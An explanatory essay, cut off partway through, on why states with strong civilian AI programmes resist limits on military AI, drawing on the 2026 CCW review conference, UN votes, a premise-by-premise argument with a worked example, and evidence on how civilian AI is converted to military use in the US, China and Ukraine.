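# Why states that invest heavily in civilian AI research resist limits on military AI

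## The limits proposed for military AI and the states that refuse them

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use or that engineers develop for them, from software that schedules truck repairs or sorts satellite photographs to systems that pick out targets and steer weapons. Since 2014 governments have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss limits on one kind of military AI, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. They have not yet agreed on any binding rule. One explanation is that states with large civilian AI programmes expect to turn civilian work into military capability and therefore have the most to lose from a limit. A country's civilian AI programme consists of the AI research, companies, skilled people, chips and data centres that serve non-military purposes, whoever pays for them,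 so a privately funded laboratory in California belongs to the American programme as much as a public university does.

Autonomous weapons are a small part of military AI, but most of the treaty diplomacy concerns them. A program that suggests targets to an officer, who then decides whether to fire, is military AI but not an autonomous weapon. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, makes this distinction about the AI-assisted systems that armies have used in Ukraine and the Middle East. Autonomous weapons are rarer. Activists cited in the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not been widely deployed. A treaty on autonomous weapons would still leave armed forces free to use civilian AI for logistics, intelligence and planning.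 This counts a little against the idea that investment in civilian AI explains why states resist limits, because the limit under discussion in Geneva would block only one of many military uses of civilian AI.

### What a limit could cover

Agreed limits on military AI differ a good deal in how much they require of states. A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. A political declaration is a public promise, and a government that breaks it damages only its reputation. In Geneva, some delegations eventually proposed combining the two in a single document with binding and non-binding parts.

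An arms limit can ban possession of a weapon or only its use. The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines forbids use, stockpiling, production and transfer, and requires its members to destroy the mines they hold. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons forbids use and transfer but not production or stockpiling. The choice matters more for AI than it did for mines, because a rule on possession might require inspectors to examine software and perhaps the companies that write it, while a rule on use applies to commanders in war and not to laboratories.

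The proposals also differ in breadth. Some campaigners have wanted a total ban on autonomous weapons. Most proposals now follow what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which bans some systems and regulates the rest. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would ban weapons that target people and any system whose workings and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under conditions such as limits on the type of target and the area and duration of an attack, and requirements for human supervision. An air-defence system that shoots down incoming missiles could meet these conditions.

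### The Geneva convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) explains that the treaty is a framework, with each of its five protocols holding the rules for one category of weapon. Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol. A Group of Governmental Experts, in practice a meeting of diplomats open to all 128 parties, prepares texts on autonomous weapons between the convention's larger meetings. A Review Conference about every five years decides what the group should do next.

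The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal by objecting, even if the other 127 support it. The rule applies at every stage, including the agenda of a meeting, the decision to begin negotiating and the final treaty text.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so a government that wanted to stay outside could let the others negotiate and then decline to join. Blocking the negotiation goes further, because it prevents any state from adopting the rule within the CCW. Willing states can still negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty.

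### The Review Conference of November 2026

More preparation preceded the Seventh Review Conference than any earlier meeting on the subject. In early September the expert group had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, the CCW's name for these weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards possible treaty talks. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

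Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States responded in a working paper of 4 November by proposing five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. Britain, Germany and France took a middle position. According to a campaigner in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), they wanted negotiations that left the legal status of the result open. Russia had announced no position.

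On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over whether observers could speak. Løvold (2026) had reported the day before, in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, that diplomats expected the objection and that it was aimed at the European Union. Once substantive debate began, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

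*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed behind closed doors. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome, but news agencies report the same result. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the majority's proposal in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. The text listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Negotiating a protocol means bargaining over a text that will legally bind its members, whereas an instrument can be almost any document, including a set of guidelines. Delegates had also qualified the purpose of the text, so that it would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only where necessary.

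On Friday afternoon, a compromise "framework protocol" appeared on the screen. Nobody seemed sure what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols under it. Delegates said privately that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations.

The majority kept making concessions through the night. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the presumption was dropped. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". The instrument no longer had to be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate"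 instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The conference closed on Saturday 21 November, a day late. Under the final document, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. They will decide by consensus, so every state keeps its veto over a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, defended the compromise as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

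The United States and Russia, the two chief objectors, both hold that existing humanitarian law is enough, as does Israel. But the United States had put forward a programme of its own, while Russia fought over procedure and then over individual words until the last hour. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, attributes the weakening of the outcome especially to Russian opposition. Under a consensus rule, one objector can stay quiet while another objects, so that night's bargaining is poor evidence of how far the United States would have gone alone. China is not among the blockers in any of these accounts.

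### Votes, declarations and head counts

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on disarmament are recommendations. It has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each resolution goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all 193 members, and then to the full Assembly. Vote totals differ between the committee and the Assembly partly because some delegations miss a vote.

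| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The committee approved the first of these resolutions on 1 November 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Attendance explains part of the apparent jump in support from December 2023 to December 2024. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added the last five votes of 2024, raising the total from 161 in committee to 166. On 29 October 2026, two and a half weeks before the Geneva conference, 163 states voted for the latest resolution.

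The totals have barely changed, although some states have changed their votes. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* records three votes against in 2024, from Belarus, North Korea and Russia. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists fifteen abstainers, including China, India, Israel and Türkiye, as well as Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states, which have reason to worry about the Russian army. In 2025 the United States and Israel voted against, together with Belarus, Burundi, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States had neither voted against nor abstained the year before. China abstained again. India, which had voted against in 2023 and abstained in 2024,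 did neither in 2025.

A vote in favour commits a government to little, so the votes against are more informative. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to finish a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A state can support that while doubting that a treaty should follow.

On the same day, the Assembly voted on two wider texts. One dealt with military AI in general, and its main practical step was to convene informal exchanges among states in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The other demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and Britain and France joined the United States and Russia in voting against it. Neither Britain nor France had voted against the resolution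 on autonomous weapons, so a government's position can depend on the kind of military AI.

Political declarations have also failed to win consistent support from the largest powers. The main forum for them is the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, held in The Hague in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States endorsed the documents from The Hague and Seoul, while China endorsed only the one from The Hague. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. Neither the United States nor China signed. The declaration created no legal duty, so a fear of binding law cannot explain their refusal. The American refusal is harder to explain than China's, because in Geneva nine months later the United States argued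 that non-binding rules were better than binding ones.

Estimates of how many states want a treaty vary by source and date. The usual figures come from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for one. Edwards reports that before the Review Conference the campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, more than 70 ready to move to negotiations, and only about a dozen opposed, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The CCW has 128 parties, so the 130 must include states outside it. Halfway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and Reuters put the number at around 100. The campaign has an interest in a large total, and "open to negotiating" is a broad category. But even the lower count is a large majority of the parties, and neither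 the campaign nor the voting records show more than a dozen or so firm opponents.

That small group, together with the states that abstain or leave declarations unsigned, includes both leaders in civilian AI and states far behind them. The United States and China have the world's two strongest civilian AI programmes, and Israel's is large for a country of its size. Russia, which did the most to strip the Geneva text of substance, is not a leader in civilian AI, and North Korea and Belarus are further behind still. It is unclear whether the leaders resist limits because of what their civilian programmes might give their armed forces, or for reasons they share with governments that have no such programmes to protect.

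## The argument, premise by premise

The argument that a large civilian AI programme gives a state its own reason to refuse limits has six premises:

1. Engineers can convert civilian AI work into military capability.
2. The state can direct that conversion.
3. A larger civilian base therefore promises a larger military lead.
4. Limits would cost such a state that lead and would burden its civilian sector.
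5. The state cannot be sure that its rivals would comply, so it refuses.
6. Rivals read its refusal and its civilian strength as a threat and race to build military AI, which makes limits look costlier still.

The refusal to accept limits on military AI follows from the first five premises. The sixth describes what that refusal leads to, and a reader could reject it and still accept the other five.

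### What would count against each premise

Converting a civilian model to military use takes work, even when the model is excellent. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) says the costs include research for the particular military use, fitting the model to military hardware, testing it in military settings and making it compatible with existing defence systems. Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, argues that foundation models lower these costs. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks, so the same model can answer customers' questions or help to analyse intelligence. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) goes further, claiming that armed forces can "easily" adapt civilian facial recognition and language processing, but it leaves out most of the costs Hickey lists. The premise would be false if armed forces with full access to the best civilian models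 spent as much money and time on military AI as forces without it.

The premise that a government can direct civilian AI toward military use matters because companies own most of the leading models and employ most of the people who can build them. A government needs contracts, laws or pressure to get these companies to do military work. The premise would be false if so many companies refused that the armed forces could find no substitute. One company's refusal would be weak evidence against it, since a competitor could take the contract.

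Premise 3 compares states. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a 2025 paper, draws the usual inference that advances in AI will affect both economic and military power because the technology is dual-use, meaning it has civilian and military applications. But a state can gain military power without gaining a lead over other states. A small state might buy foreign models or download free ones. If such states regularly fielded military AI as good as the leaders', the premise would be false even if conversion from civilian to military use worked everywhere.

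A state that accepts limits could lose both its military lead and some of its civilian growth. Governments have expressed the worry about civilian growth in writing. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019) records that the parties endorsed guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One principle is that measures under the convention should not hamper peaceful uses of "intelligent autonomous technologies" or access to them. A working paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022) repeats this principle.

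Richard Moyes disputed this principle in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), written for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons. Moyes thought it implausible that states would ban sensors and computers by accident, and pointed out that the ban on blinding lasers had not affected civilian technology. But that ban is an easy case, because hardly any civilian product resembles a blinding laser. Moyes took the worry about access more seriously, since a treaty could lead governments to restrict transfers of goods they consider dual-use.

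A limit on military AI could even help the civilian sector. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that armed forces increasingly rely on public cloud computing, foundation models and researchers, which blurs the line between civilian and military assets, and that clear rules would protect civilian research. Half of Premise 4 would fail if a limit came into force and civilian companies carried on as before, or if the companies themselves lobbied for a limit.

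States doubt each other's compliance because no outside authority can force them to keep an arms control agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that a state may break one if it expects an edge over its competitors. A reliable method for detecting banned software would count against the premise, as would a record of states accepting limits they could not check. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions require no formal inspections, so uncertainty does not always prevent agreement. However, the largest military powers, which are the states the argument is about, stayed out of the landmine ban.

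The feedback in premise 6 would not occur if rivals' military AI programmes grew at the same pace regardless of what the leader signed or how strong its companies were. The word "race" is also imprecise here. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military competition in AI does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race, but that the perception of a race could still lead states to cut corners on testing.

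### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the premises combine. Suppose that a state must choose between a treaty and a race. The race would bring it a military lead worth *a* and harm worth *r*, from expense, accidents and a greater risk of war, so racing is worth *a* − *r*. The treaty would cost its civilian sector *c*. A rival might also cheat undetected, with probability *q* and damage *d*, so the treaty is worth −*c* − *qd*. The state prefers the treaty when −*c* − *qd* is greater than *a* − *r*, which rearranges to

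*r* > *a* + *c* + *qd*

The left side is the harm the treaty avoids, and the right side is everything the state gives up or risks by signing. For a state that expects to fall behind in a race, *a* is negative. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units.

| | State expecting to lead | State expecting to trail |
|---|---|---|
| Lead expected from racing (*a*) | 3 | −3 |
| Cost to the civilian sector (*c*) | 1 | 0.2 |
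| Expected damage from cheating (*qd* = 0.5 × 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | −1.8 |
| Harm avoided (*r*) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Decision | Refuses | Signs |

The leader refuses by a narrow margin. It would sign if it expected a lead of less than 2.5, if the civilian cost fell below 0.5, or if inspections brought the chance of undetected cheating below one in four. The trailing state would sign even if it were certain its rival would cheat, because its total would still be only −0.8. That result depends on secret cheating doing less damage than an open race. If it does, better inspection matters mainly for persuading the leader.

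Since *a* is the lead that a state expects, a state that expects a large enough lead will refuse even if it is mistaken. The lead could also come from a source other than civilian AI, such as a state-run arms industry. A state with the trailing state's low civilian cost would refuse if it expected a lead of 3.3 or more from such a source. Observers therefore cannot tell from a refusal alone whether civilian AI contributed to it.

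The feedback in premise 6, in which racing makes agreement harder, holds only if distrust and the value of being ahead grow faster than the damage from racing. If a rival's build-up raised the leader's estimate of the chance of undetected cheating from 0.5 to 0.7, the leader's total would rise to 5.4 and a treaty would look worse. But a fiercer race also does more harm, and if *r* rose above 5.4, the leader would sign.

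The example also leaves out bargaining. By signing, the leader loses 0.5 and the trailing state gains 6.3, so if the two can be measured in the same units, a concession worth slightly more than 0.5 to the leader would leave both better off. The argument assumes that states cannot find such a concession or cannot trust each other to deliver it. A treaty on autonomous weapons alone would reduce both *a* and *r*, since states could keep competing in every other kind of military AI. Whether the leader would find the narrower treaty more attractive depends on which shrank more.

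### Who has argued which part

No single author appears to have stated the whole argument. Its oldest part is the idea that AI is dual-use. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who created the chatbot ELIZA in 1966, warned of this early on, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*.

Three publications from 2019 contain most of the rest of the argument. In *State of AI*, Slijper, Beck and Kayser (2019) compared seven countries for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. They found that AI innovation came mainly from private companies, that most of the seven governments considered cooperation with those companies necessary for defence, and that civilian and military research in China had become hard to separate. They also found that most of the seven thought existing law adequate, and that South Korea feared regulation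 would hamper civilian AI. These findings cover conversion, direction and the harm limits could do to civilian AI, but Slijper and colleagues did not claim that strength in civilian AI caused the opposition to new law.

Their report conflicts with the argument on two points. They expected autonomous weapons to spread so widely that any military advantage would be "temporary and limited", which contradicts premise 3. They also noted that in Russia the state, rather than the civilian sector, tends to lead research in information technology. On racing, they quoted the American analyst Paul Scharre, who thought the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons was the assumption that others might, and that this assumption could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

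Haner and Garcia (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, came closest to premise 3. They identified the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the leading developers of autonomous weapons, and assessed them by their intentions, their record in building weapons hardware and their expertise in AI software. A strong base in AI research therefore counted directly towards a state's military prospects. They also noted that China pressed companies to transfer technology to the state, while some American companies refused military work. Yet they credited the European Union with the largest pool of AI researchers and still looked to it to lead on global norms, because they expected no action from the United States under its "America First" policy. The European Union would be an odd choice for that role if a large civilian research base caused states to refuse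 limits on military AI.

*How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Maas, 2019) addressed the military AI race that many observers expected. Maas drew on the history of nuclear weapons to argue that established norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. The paper examined whether limits could work, and did not set out to explain why states strong in civilian AI might refuse them.

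Later work connected more of the premises. Lamberth and Scharre weigh a weapon's perceived military value against its perceived horribleness, and ask whether states can define a limit, comply with it and check each other's compliance. Their perceived military value corresponds roughly to *a* in the inequality, and their verification problem to *q*. They add that states often keep their options open when they are unsure what a new technology will be worth. Hickey links the most premises, from cheap conversion through economic growth and military power to states that misread each other's intentions. But Hickey focuses on this misunderstanding and does not argue that a large civilian base makes a state refuse limits, which is the step with the least support in earlier work.

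### Three simpler explanations

Perhaps states with strong militaries resist limits on any useful technology, whether its origins are civilian or military. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states have largely outlawed chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering but are also far more valuable. An undated article in E-International Relations likewise predicts that the major powers will keep opposing a ban on autonomous weapons, given their record with other weapons. If so, military strength should predict resistance, and investment in civilian AI should not improve the prediction. Russia fits this explanation better than it fits the argument from civilian AI.

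Another possible explanation is that dual-use technology is hard to regulate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes this view to sceptics, who expect AI to be exceptionally hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology from the civilian world (CNAS 2022). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly suggests that the moment for arms control "may not be now", partly because AI is digital and advances in small laboratories. These difficulties could explain why a treaty would be weak or slow, but not why only some states object. Austria and Mexico face the same drafting problems as the United States and still asked for a protocol within a year.

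The third possible explanation is distrust between rivals. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible restrictions but unwilling to limit themselves when adversaries might not. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) lists Ukraine and South Korea among the signatories. Both have hostile neighbours with large armies, so distrust alone did not prevent a signature, at least on a non-binding text. Britain, France, Germany and Canada also signed, which the civilian-AI argument finds difficult to explain because they have considerable civilian AI programmes. By late February, endorsements had risen to 40, still without the United States or China, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

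Premise 5 already includes distrust, and premise 4 includes the reluctance to give up something valuable. The civilian-AI argument adds the more specific prediction that, among states with similar armies and enemies, those with larger civilian AI programmes will resist limits more. It also predicts that these states will object most to limits that affect civilian work, such as inspections of software companies, and least to rules on how commanders use a finished weapon.

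States may also resist limits on military AI because they fear being cut off from civilian AI. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) attributes the harder line of emerging powers to a fear of wider technology controls, after the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China. It gives China's abstention of November 2023 as an example. In the worked example, the trailing state would refuse only if its civilian cost rose from 0.2 to at least 6.5. A state that expected to trail by 0.5 would refuse at a cost of 4. If this fear explains China's position, China should object mainly to controls on technology transfer and be more willing to accept a ban on the use of autonomous weapons.

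## How civilian AI research becomes military capability

Engineers can convert some kinds of civilian AI work into military capability much more easily than others. Moving a civilian product into a military organisation usually takes less time than changing the equipment, tests and habits around it.

### What a civilian programme supplies

Trained models are the easiest product of civilian AI research to transfer to military use. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that engineers can copy to another computer in hours. One that translates and summarises documents for a law firm can do the same for an intelligence office. Some developers publish their weights, and an armed force can use these open-weight models without anyone's permission. For other models, it needs the developer's cooperation, which companies sometimes refuse.

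However, a model is useful only for what it has learned. Language models have processed a great deal of public text but few radar returns or sonar recordings. Software for driverless cars is also less suited to military needs than it appears. Chatham House, a research institute in London, explains that these cars use probabilities to make best guesses about other drivers, and that autonomous systems work best when there is little uncertainty in their surroundings. Most drivers obey the rules of the road, but an enemy deliberately creates uncertainty by hiding, jamming sensors and changing tactics.

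Skilled people move into military work more slowly than files do, because they need security clearances and have to learn how soldiers use the equipment. Keeping them there is also an old problem. In 1896 Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, complained that most of the sailors who became proficient with electricity left for civilian life. Ding and Dafoe (2021) recount his complaint in *Engines of Power*, a study of how electricity changed warfare. They think armed forces that adopt AI will need links to a wide pool of AI engineers more than to star researchers, because general models have to be fitted to many particular military tasks.

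A government that only wants computing power can use civilian chips and data centres almost unchanged. The chips that train a shopping assistant can also train a program that recognises tanks. In the First World War, as Ding and Dafoe note, the American War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres so that war industries could have more. A government could ration computing time in the same way. Secret work is harder because it needs guarded buildings, isolated networks and staff with security clearances. A missile has room only for a small computer, so engineers have to shrink models that run in data centres before it can use them.

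Data is the part of civilian AI research that transfers least well to military use. Internet companies hold billions of photographs of people and cars, but very few infrared images of camouflaged artillery. Methods transfer better. For example, geologists and navies can share techniques because both measure small disturbances in the earth's magnetic field, geologists to find ore and navies to find submarines. But mining companies have no recordings of foreign submarines' magnetic signatures to sell to navies.

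Armies can use small civilian drones and their cameras in war with hardly any modification, as both sides in Ukraine have shown since 2022. They fly consumer quadcopters, many made by the Chinese company DJI, to find targets and drop grenades, and they build attack drones from the motors, cameras and flight controllers that hobbyists use for racing. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine struck several Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. President Volodymyr Zelensky said 117 drones took part. They flew with ArduPilot, free flight-control software that began as a hobby project.

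Much of Ukraine's drone development converts civilian electronics rather than AI research, since an autopilot keeps a drone level and on course but does not choose a target. Some newer drones also carry small computers that use AI to keep the drone on a target the pilot has already picked if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine did all this without one of the world's large civilian AI programmes. Its experience therefore supports the premise that civilian technology can be converted to military use, but counts against the premise that a larger civilian base brings a larger military lead.

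### From a working model to a fielded system

An armed force that has obtained a model still has to adapt it, give it access to secret data, connect it to weapons and networks, test it, train people to use it and decide how to fight with it. Adaptation has become the cheapest of these steps because engineers can adjust a general model with a modest number of examples, or with written instructions alone, instead of training a new model for each task. This fits Hickey's argument that foundation models lower the cost of conversion.

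Secrecy causes the next delay. Armed forces keep their classified networks apart from the internet, and security officials have to approve new software even on ordinary military networks. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI tools, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, about eight weeks late, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). This was about as easy as conversion gets, since ChatGPT was already a finished product with many civilian users and the approval covered only unclassified work.

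Connecting software to weapons costs far more. A program that recognises aircraft has to take images from a radar or camera that another company built and deliver its answer in a fraction of a second, without disrupting anything else on board. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019), an article in *International Security*, traces how much harder this has become. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. The number of pairs of parts that might conflict grows much faster than the number of parts, from about 45,000 pairs among 300 parts to 45 billion among 300,000. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Gilli and Gilli blame software engineering for most of the delays in advanced weapons, so adding AI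 to them is likely to cause further delays.

Testing takes longer for weapons than for office tools because their mistakes do more harm. A company can release a chatbot that is sometimes wrong and correct it later. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, treats validation and verification as obstacles to autonomy and discusses the limits of existing methods. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether a system built to that specification does what its users need. Both are difficult for a model that learned from examples, because engineers cannot predict its behaviour from its code or test every situation that might arise on a battlefield. An updated model may need testing all over again, so the frequent releases that civilian developers regard as progress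 create more work for weapons testers.

Armed forces must also train users and revise their doctrine, the agreed way in which they fight. The United States was slow to do both, and money and better engineering would not have removed the delays. Ding and Dafoe report that the US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully. Senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea, because it let superiors on land give orders to captains who had been out of reach. Training also lagged. Fiske proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, but the United States formed one only in 1898, during the war with Spain.

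### Commercial language models in the American armed forces

The United States has the largest documented case of armed forces adopting commercial language models. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by mid-June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). At the end of August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The platform is open to 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), and more than 2 million people used it in a single week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

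Daily and weekly counts are not comparable, so the last two figures do not show how fast use grew over the summer. But they do show that a very large organisation can give most of its staff access to civilian models within a year. The figures do not measure whether the staff fight better as a result, because they count both clerks who use a model to shorten an email and analysts who use one to find a convoy.

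Military operations also use commercial AI. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyze drone video with image recognition, much of it from commercial companies. In February 2024, American forces used Maven software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and people checked what the software proposed. Adapting the technology took substantial work by the armed forces, which supplied the video, had people label the objects in it, and connected the results to the systems officers use to plan strikes.

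### Military-civil fusion and who wins Chinese contracts

China has an explicit policy of turning civilian technology to military use. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, partly to make the arms industry more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence policy. The policy aims to bring civilian technology, money and talent into the armed forces, and to make the arms industry compete by opening military contracts to civilian suppliers. Beijing has used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years, but the policy's goals appear unchanged.

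The best evidence on whether the policy works comes from purchasing records. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and language models to sort the notices, and checked a sample by hand. They found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract, and classified the 338 that had won two or more.

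| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more contracts | Known value of contracts | Average known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies that report no state ownership, which McFaul and colleagues call nontraditional vendors, made up almost three-quarters of the suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But state-owned enterprises received more than 60 per cent of the known money. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to defence, and the leader, China Electronics Technology Group, won 90 contracts. The nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts for which they appear as bidders,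 about the same as the state-owned enterprises. This is weak evidence of fair competition, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids.

A "nontraditional" vendor is also not necessarily a civilian one. The most successful of these vendors, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation, and has close links to iFlytek, a large speech-recognition company. That looks like civilian AI being converted to military use. Sichuan Tengden, however, is a private company that got much of its expertise from the arms industry. Its founder, who started the company in 2016, was an engineer who had helped to design fighter aircraft at a state institute. Tengden sold a medium-sized combat drone to the Rocket Force, the PLA's missile branch, in one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete weapon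 system.

University contracts are clearer evidence that civilian research reaches the armed forces. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates as a low security risk, won five.

The 2,090 notices that give a value total only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending runs to several hundred billion dollars a year. The records exclude classified contracts, which probably favour state-owned enterprises even more, because the state still shields those enterprises from competition for major weapons. Purchases grew from 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues do not attribute the spread of new suppliers to military-civil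 fusion, because China's technology industry was booming in the same years.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its language models. Private companies rather than state-owned enterprises have won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Some pilot projects have begun. Small firms can adapt an open-weight model quickly and without experience in missiles or radar.

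Chinese ambitions go much further. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul read thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years and found that the PLA wanted AI in every domain of war, to advise commanders, improve sensors and combine data from many sources. The requests show what the PLA wants to buy, but they are little evidence of whether any supplier can deliver it.

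### Why sceptics expect conversion to be slow

In *The Role of Civilian Innovation* (2019), Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher on arms control and emerging technology, made the most direct case against the idea that civilian innovation is easily converted to military use. She begins by noting that both sides of the debate over banning autonomous weapons cite civilian innovation. Campaigners say it will soon make these weapons possible, so governments must ban them urgently, while opponents say it makes a ban impractical. Both assume that armed forces can readily obtain and use what civilian companies invent.

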